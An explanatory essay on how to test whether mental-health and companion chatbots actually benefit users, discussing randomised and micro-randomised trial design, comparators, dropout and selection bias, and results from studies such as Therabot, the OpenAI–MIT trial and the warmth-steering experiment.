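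To establish whether following the policy benefits users, researchers would have to vary the app's behaviour and track its users over time. They could randomly assign consenting users to versions of an app that follow the policy to different degrees, with another group receiving the guide, and compare how the users were living some months later. If closer compliance reliably went with better lives, the maker could use the pass rate as a proxy for benefit when testing its next version. But the evidence would apply only to similar users and similar changes, and it would weaken if the maker began training the app to score well with the grader.

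Developers can often act on a failed test without such a link. They don't need a trial to conclude that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a suicidal user to harm himself, and finding one reply that does so is good reason to delay the release.

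## Finding out whether the user is better off

Suppose that Nadia uses her app for eight weeks, makes up with her friend and feels better. The app may not have caused this, because friends often make up without help. She might also have done just as well with the two-page guide that the specification names as the app's comparator.

### What would have happened otherwise

The *causal effect* of the app on Nadia is the difference between how her life goes with the app and how it would have gone with the comparator. Let *Y*(app) be her wellbeing after eight weeks with the app, on a scale from 0 to 100, and *Y*(guide) what it would have been after eight weeks with the guide. The effect is *Y*(app) − *Y*(guide). If she rises from 50 to 70 with the app but would have reached 74 with the guide, the app has left her 4 points worse off than the guide would have. Nobody can observe both numbers, because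 she lives through those eight weeks only once.

A before-and-after comparison uses her starting score in place of *Y*(guide). This usually makes the app look more effective than it is, because people tend to download a support app when they feel unusually bad, and many of them would have recovered somewhat anyway. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a single session with a chatbot, distress among the 173 people who answered a month later had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and by 7.26 points in the control group. A before-and-after study would have attributed all 9.84 points to the chatbot, but the comparison with the control group supports only 2.58.

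In a *randomised trial*, researchers decide by lottery who gets the app and who gets the guide. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, such as how forgiving their friends are. The guide group's average result is therefore a fair estimate of how the app group would have done with the guide.

This works only if researchers compare the groups that the lottery created. Suppose 500 people get the app, it makes 200 of them miserable, and those 200 delete it. If the researchers analyse only the 300 who kept using it, the app will look better than it is. Researchers usually prevent this with an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which counts people in the group they were assigned to, whatever they went on to do. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of the wellness app Flourish, used this kind of analysis.

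### Therabot and the waiting list

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) reports that they recruited 210 adults for a trial through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and for another four weeks they could start conversations themselves.

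Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% in Therabot users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in users at risk of an eating disorder. Users spent about six hours with the chatbot during the trial.

Therabot's users improved more than the people on the waiting list, but these percentages are before-and-after changes and so overstate Therabot's effect. The waiting list is also a weak comparator, because almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were getting no other treatment and the trial therefore mostly compared the chatbot with very little help. The study's senior author compares the results with those of the best outpatient therapy, but nobody in the trial was assigned to a therapist, and patients in other studies may have been more or less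 ill.

The trial also tested Therabot together with staff who checked its conversations and were ready to step in if a participant was in danger or Therabot replied badly. An app without such staff might do worse, and Dartmouth quotes the first author as saying that no such system is ready to work alone in mental health. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a review, calls the trial important groundwork and recommends larger ones, ideally with an active comparator, meaning something that might also help.

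### A better comparator, a different verdict

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), 44 people used a therapy chatbot for three weeks, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 got no treatment. On a standard depression questionnaire, the therapy chatbot group did better than the untreated group by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically vary), which is a moderate effect. But the ChatGPT group also did better than the untreated group, by 0.44, and the two chatbot groups didn't differ significantly on any measure.

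A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its therapy chatbot reduces depression, and a critic could point out that it hadn't been shown to do more than a free general assistant, but neither should claim much from this trial. The groups were so small that it could have missed a real difference between the chatbots. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and wellbeing. The therapy chatbot group also lost more of its participants, and only 39% of the group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

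For loneliness, the obvious comparison is with another person. In a trial of 296 first-semester students, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Loneliness among the students who texted a person fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

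Yet *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companion apps eased loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. That experiment measured short-term relief, while the students' trial measured change over two weeks, so the two results are compatible if the relief is real but brief. The pattern was milder for the breakup chatbot, whose advantage was smaller after a month than after seven days. An app's maker can therefore get better results by choosing when to question users, as well as by choosing a weak comparator.

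In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned participants to spend 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results for the 183 participants. Replika made no overall difference to their loneliness, social health or relationships. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. This is mildly reassuring about Replika, but people assigned to use a companion may be much less drawn to it than people who sought one out.

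### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The best-known trial of ordinary chatbot use had no control group without a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

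Participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they spent less time socialising with people. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the change of season could explain both. Because the trial can only compare different ways of using ChatGPT, it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better than not using it.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk, so this may be because lonelier people talked for longer, rather than because heavy use does harm. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint statement by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, says that the link with extended use is not causal.

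The study did assign topics and voices at random, but the analysis weakens these comparisons too. The researchers adjusted their results for minutes of daily use, which the assigned voice had itself affected (4.35 minutes a day with text, 6.16 with the engaging voice). Someone who types for six minutes when most people stop after four may be a different kind of person from someone who talks for six minutes when most people do, so comparing the two loses some of the balance that random assignment had created. With that caveat, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less dependent on the chatbot.

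### Warmth by the dose

Companies keep adjusting how warm their chatbots are, so it would help to know how different amounts of warmth affect users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied warmth much as a drug trial varies a dose. The study used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights are public, and a *steering vector*, which is a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. This vector made the model more or less *relationship-seeking*, meaning inclined to joke, show feelings, claim experiences of its own and take an interest in the user. Adding or subtracting different amounts of the vector produced five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1).

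In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed emotional subjects or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Over the same month, users of the warm versions grew sadder about conversations ending and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment was strongest at a moderate dose of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28 on the warmth scale, so commercial chatbots were already fairly close to the dose that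 produced the most attachment.

The warm versions improved users' mood just after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit also faded. After four weeks, they had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a very small average effect. A company that measured mood only after each session would have concluded that warmth works and missed the lack of benefit at four weeks.

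Whether emotional conversations seem harmful again depends on the comparison group. People who had them for a month ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). But compared with people who had chatted only once, they were no worse off, and those who had discussed politics had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful. This is less certain than their other results because people were not randomly assigned to the different trials.

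### When people choose the AI

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings have chosen to, but studies that assign participants at random normally ignore that choice. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments that took it into account. They first asked participants whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and roughly two-thirds chose the AI. They then assigned each participant a partner at random, so some got their choice and others didn't. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

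After five minutes of texting, participants who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation much higher than everyone else did. Those who had wanted a person but got the AI gave it about the same ratings as others gave a human partner, though they were somewhat more satisfied. The AI's replies were equally empathetic in both cases, as scored by another model, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them. Averaging all the participants together would have understated how much people like an AI they have chosen, and overstated how much it appeals to people who turn to it because nobody else is available.

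The conversation also affected which partner participants preferred afterward. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared even among people who had originally wanted a person.

These experiments measured how much people liked a short conversation and whom they would choose next, neither of which shows whether they were better off. The human partner was also an untrained stranger, and so a poor proxy for Nadia's sister. Assignment was not fully random either, though the flaw was small: the software moved participants to the AI if no human partner turned up within three minutes.

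The paper's fourth study is the OpenAI and MIT trial again. It has the same 981 participants, the same 28 days and the same nine conditions, and Shi and colleagues refer readers to Fang and colleagues for the other results. Anyone counting up the evidence should therefore count it once. What it adds is a new outcome. The share of participants who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would discuss them with a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (They could say yes to both.)

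The overall rise could have happened without the trial, since more people were turning to chatbots anyway. But the trial assigned topics by lottery, and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points after personal conversations and fell by 1.2 after non-personal ones. That is good evidence that talking to a chatbot about personal matters makes people want to do it again. Yet personal conversations also lowered dependence, as reported earlier. Because the same people scored as less dependent on one questionnaire and keener on AI on another, a company and its critics could each cite the trial as support.

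In the trial by Shi and colleagues, 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) remained in the analysis after the researchers removed those who missed too many daily tasks, used the chatbot too little or skipped surveys. If people who found the conversations upsetting were more likely to stop, the results would look better than they should. By comparison, 89% of participants completed the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

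### Following users without a lottery

None of these trials lasted a year, and few participants used a chatbot heavily. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. To learn about people who have made a companion part of their lives, researchers have mostly had to observe users who chose to do so.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI. More intense use was associated with higher wellbeing. But people who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, and the gap was wider among those who used the app intensely or confided in it more.

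*Selection* is one reason for caution. People with few friends were more likely to use the app for companionship, and having few friends is bad for wellbeing with or without an app. The researchers can adjust for the number of friends, but not for things they didn't ask about, such as a bereavement. A survey of current users also misses people who stopped using the app, whether because they hated it or because it helped them so much that they no longer needed it.

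*Reverse causation* is also possible. If unhappy people seek companionship from chatbots, companionship use will be associated with unhappiness even if the chatbots do no harm or help a little. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility, but it is harder to find in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's article about the survey. The article also says that intense use among people with small social networks was associated with poor wellbeing. In the paper's figures, however, more intense use was associated with higher wellbeing overall, and the link was stronger for people with smaller networks.

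Surveying the same people again can show what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The two studies may share many participants, since the same team recruited users of the same app from Prolific, a paid-survey website.

People who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to continue, and intense users at the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time with people in person. The researchers attribute this to chatbots displacing human company. But use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. The link was indirect, through use at the second survey, when the researchers also measured wellbeing and time with people. Someone who lost her job might see fewer friends, talk to the chatbot more and feel worse, and she would fit this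 pattern even though the chatbot caused none of it.

The study also had high dropout, because about 704 of the original 1,182 participants had left Prolific and couldn't be contacted. Nearly all of the remaining 478 or so returned, but that doesn't make up for losing the rest. People who had been less happy at the start were more likely to return, as were those who had used the app less.

Dropout can make heavy use look harmful even when nobody's wellbeing has changed. Suppose a study starts with 100 heavy users and 100 light users, and in each group half rate their happiness at 6 out of 10 and half at 4. Happy and unhappy light users return for the follow-up at the same rate, so their average stays at 5. Among the heavy users, 40 of the unhappy ones return but only 10 of the happy ones, so their average falls to 4.4.

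Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction for dropout, which estimates from the first survey how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. They also knew how many tasks each person had completed on Prolific, which helps because that number strongly predicts returning and probably has little to do with wellbeing. But they acknowledge that no correction can account for unrecorded reasons for dropping out, such as a person's life becoming busier and happier.

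Surveying people more often within a year makes it easier to tell which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries and surveyed them four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, a rise in chatbot use predicted a rise in loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Both directions are plausible, and each could reinforce the other. I think this evidence is strong enough to tell a lonely friend to be careful with companion apps, but not to tell a regulator that the harm has been established.

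### How an average can hide harm

Suppose a perfect trial finds that Nadia's app beats the guide by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale of wellbeing. The average could be made up like this:

| Users | Number | Effect of the app, compared with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Not lonely at the start | 900 | +4 |
| Lonely at the start | 100 | −12 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | +2.4 |

The maker could truthfully announce that its app makes people better off, even though the tenth of users who most needed help would have been much better off with two sheets of paper. The harm would show only if the researchers had recorded loneliness at the start and reported the two groups' results separately.

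Detecting effects on small groups also requires large trials. If 500 people get the app and 500 get the guide, and scores have a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error for the overall effect is about 2 points. For the 100 lonely users it is about 6, still small enough to detect a loss of 12. If only ten users were lonely, it would be about 19, too large to detect the same loss. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab similarly note in their joint statement that intense emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in such a small group that effects on it may not show up in averages.

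The effect in the Flourish trial did not differ significantly by demographic group or by mental health at the start. This doesn't rule out harm to a group that was too small for the harm to be detected, or to one that nobody thought to check. But if researchers check dozens of groups, some will appear to be harmed just by chance.

Even a very large trial can't show how many people the app harmed. Suppose 60% of app users make up with their friends, compared with 50% of guide readers. The app may have helped 10% of people and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 50% who would have failed with the guide and harmed 40% who would have succeeded with it. The trial can't distinguish these cases, because each person is in only one group. Measuring how users differ at the start can narrow the range of possible harm, but it rarely eliminates the uncertainty.

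The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that an average effect of zero may conceal different effects on different people. About 23% of participants came to like the AI less but grew sadder when conversations ended, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this group. When a warm version was combined with emotional conversations, there was one more person for every 11, an increase of about 9 percentage points.

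This pattern in questionnaire answers is not a diagnosis. Some people will fall into the group by chance because their answers vary from week to week. But chance should affect users of warm and cold versions equally, so it doesn't easily explain why more users of the warm versions fell into the group.

### A lottery every evening

A trial that randomises each person only once cannot measure the causal effect on Nadia individually. A *micro-randomised trial* randomises each time the app makes a decision. The same person then gets different interventions on different evenings, which suits an app that acts hundreds of times.

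*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) sets out the usual notation. At each decision point *t*, the user is either available (*I*ₜ = 1) or not (*I*ₜ = 0), and if she isn't, the app does nothing experimental. *H*ₜ is her history up to then, including what the app has tried before, and *A*ₜ is the option the lottery picks. Let *Y*ₜ₊₁ be the outcome shortly afterwards. With two options, the effect that researchers estimate is

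E[*Y*ₜ₊₁(*A*ₜ = 1) − *Y*ₜ₊₁(*A*ₜ = 0) | *I*ₜ = 1],

the average difference between what follows one option and what would have followed the other, at moments when the user was available. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) calls this the *excursion effect*. Researchers can also estimate it separately for different histories, for example to see whether comfort works on the first evening after a quarrel and stops working by the fourth.

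A trial for Nadia's app might look like this:

| Part of the trial | Choice for Nadia's app |
|---|---|
| Decision point | An evening when a user says she is upset about a quarrel and hasn't decided what to do |
| Availability | She has agreed to take part, shows no sign of being in danger and hasn't asked for a particular kind of help |
| Options | Comfort her, or offer to rehearse a conversation with the friend, with equal chances |
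| Short-term outcomes | Her mood at bedtime, and whether within three days she has decided what to do and done it |
| Long-term outcomes | At eight weeks, whether she still thinks she did the right thing, and how often she sees her friends |

Suppose 400 users have ten such evenings each, 4,000 in all. After comfort, their mood at bedtime averages 6.5 out of 10, and they act within three days 30% of the time. After a rehearsal, their mood averages 5.8, and they act 42% of the time. Rehearsing therefore lowers their mood that night by 0.7 points and leads them to act after 12 more evenings in every 100.

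The result is still an average over many people, and Nadia's own data cover only ten evenings. Suppose she acts after one of five evenings of comfort and three of five rehearsals. Even if the two worked equally well for her, a difference at least that large in favour of rehearsing would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time. Her quarrels also differ from each other, and a rehearsal on Monday may still be helping her on Thursday, when the lottery picks comfort.

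The design has two other limits. First, it mostly detects effects that appear quickly, whereas dependence may take months to form, though *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) develops methods for estimating how such interventions affect outcomes at the end of a study. Second, everyone in the trial has the app, so the trial can show which replies work best but not whether the app works better than the guide. To test that as well, the maker would need to randomly assign people to the app or the guide, then randomize the replies each night for those who got the app.

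A simpler design has each person try several versions in turn. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot that differed only in how much empathy they showed. Over the six-week study, participants often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more on average with the empathetic versions. The sample was too small to support firm conclusions about empathy.

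### After the update

A trial takes months, and the model may be changed or withdrawn in that time. The OpenAI and MIT trial tested GPT-4o, which ChatGPT no longer offers. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, free users of ChatGPT started each day with GPT-4o and moved to the smaller GPT-4o mini when they reached their message limit. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which one of the models had to be retrained while the trial was running. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Character.AI had changed its models during their year-long study, because they couldn't see the company's updates.

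An old result can still be useful after an update. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 produced much the same pattern, although different companies had made them, which suggests that some effects come from talking to any capable chatbot. Other effects depend on details such as tone. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment rises with warmth and then falls again, so an update that changes only the tone could greatly change how attached users become. People also act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

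A verifier could check whether the new version behaves like the old one in the ways that mattered in the trial. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial models for relationship-seeking, so a maker could check whether an update had moved its app from +0.2 to +0.5. If it had, the maker would need a new trial. If the app behaved the same on every measure, the old result would still be reasonable evidence, though the update might have changed something nobody thought to measure.

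Comparing each new version only with the last one is risky because small declines can add up. Suppose the original app beats the guide by 3 points, and the maker releases any update that is no more than 1 point worse than the version before it. After four updates, the app could be a point worse than the guide, even though each one passed. A better method is to keep offering the guide to a small random share of consenting new users, say 2%, and give them the app after eight weeks. The maker would then always have a current comparison with the guide.

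Personalisation raises the same problem for each user, because after a few months Nadia's app may behave unlike anybody else's. A trial can still test the method of personalising if it lasts long enough for the app to adapt. Kirk and colleagues randomised whether the model remembered earlier chats, and found that memory made no difference to users' emotional or social health after four weeks. The memory did work, since participants clearly noticed it. But its effects after a month are a poor guide to its effects after three years.

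### Trials from outside the company

Outsiders can run many of these trials without the company's data or its permission to publish. Anyone with a budget and ethical approval can recruit people and randomly assign half of them to use a public app, as Guingrich and Graziano did with Replika. They can also build their own chatbot on a rented model, or steer an open one, as Kirk and colleagues did.

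These experiments usually lose some realism. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, because they couldn't control what happened to it. That was sensible, but confiding in a companion is a large part of why people have one. Kirk and colleagues used an open model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Outsiders testing a closed app can compare using it with not using it, but they can't change its replies to find out which ones are responsible for any effect.

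Outsiders also struggle to find the people most at risk. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, 237 of the 1,131 participants donated their chat histories when asked, and those with the most to hide may well have declined. OpenAI, by contrast, could analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions automatically. A company can find a thousand heavily attached users in an afternoon, while an outside team might find only a dozen after a year of recruiting.

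In the OpenAI and MIT trial, university researchers worked with OpenAI staff who had access to the conversations. The team registered its plans in advance and published unflattering results. But OpenAI took part voluntarily, and a company with worse products could decline.

Companies already assign users at random to new versions of their products, usually to see which one people prefer or return to. To test whether users benefit, the maker of Nadia's app would add the guide as one of the versions and ask consenting users eight weeks later how their friendships were going. An outside group could assign the versions and collect the answers, while the company would supply only the version number and the hours of use. The company then couldn't see the results first and decide whether to share them.
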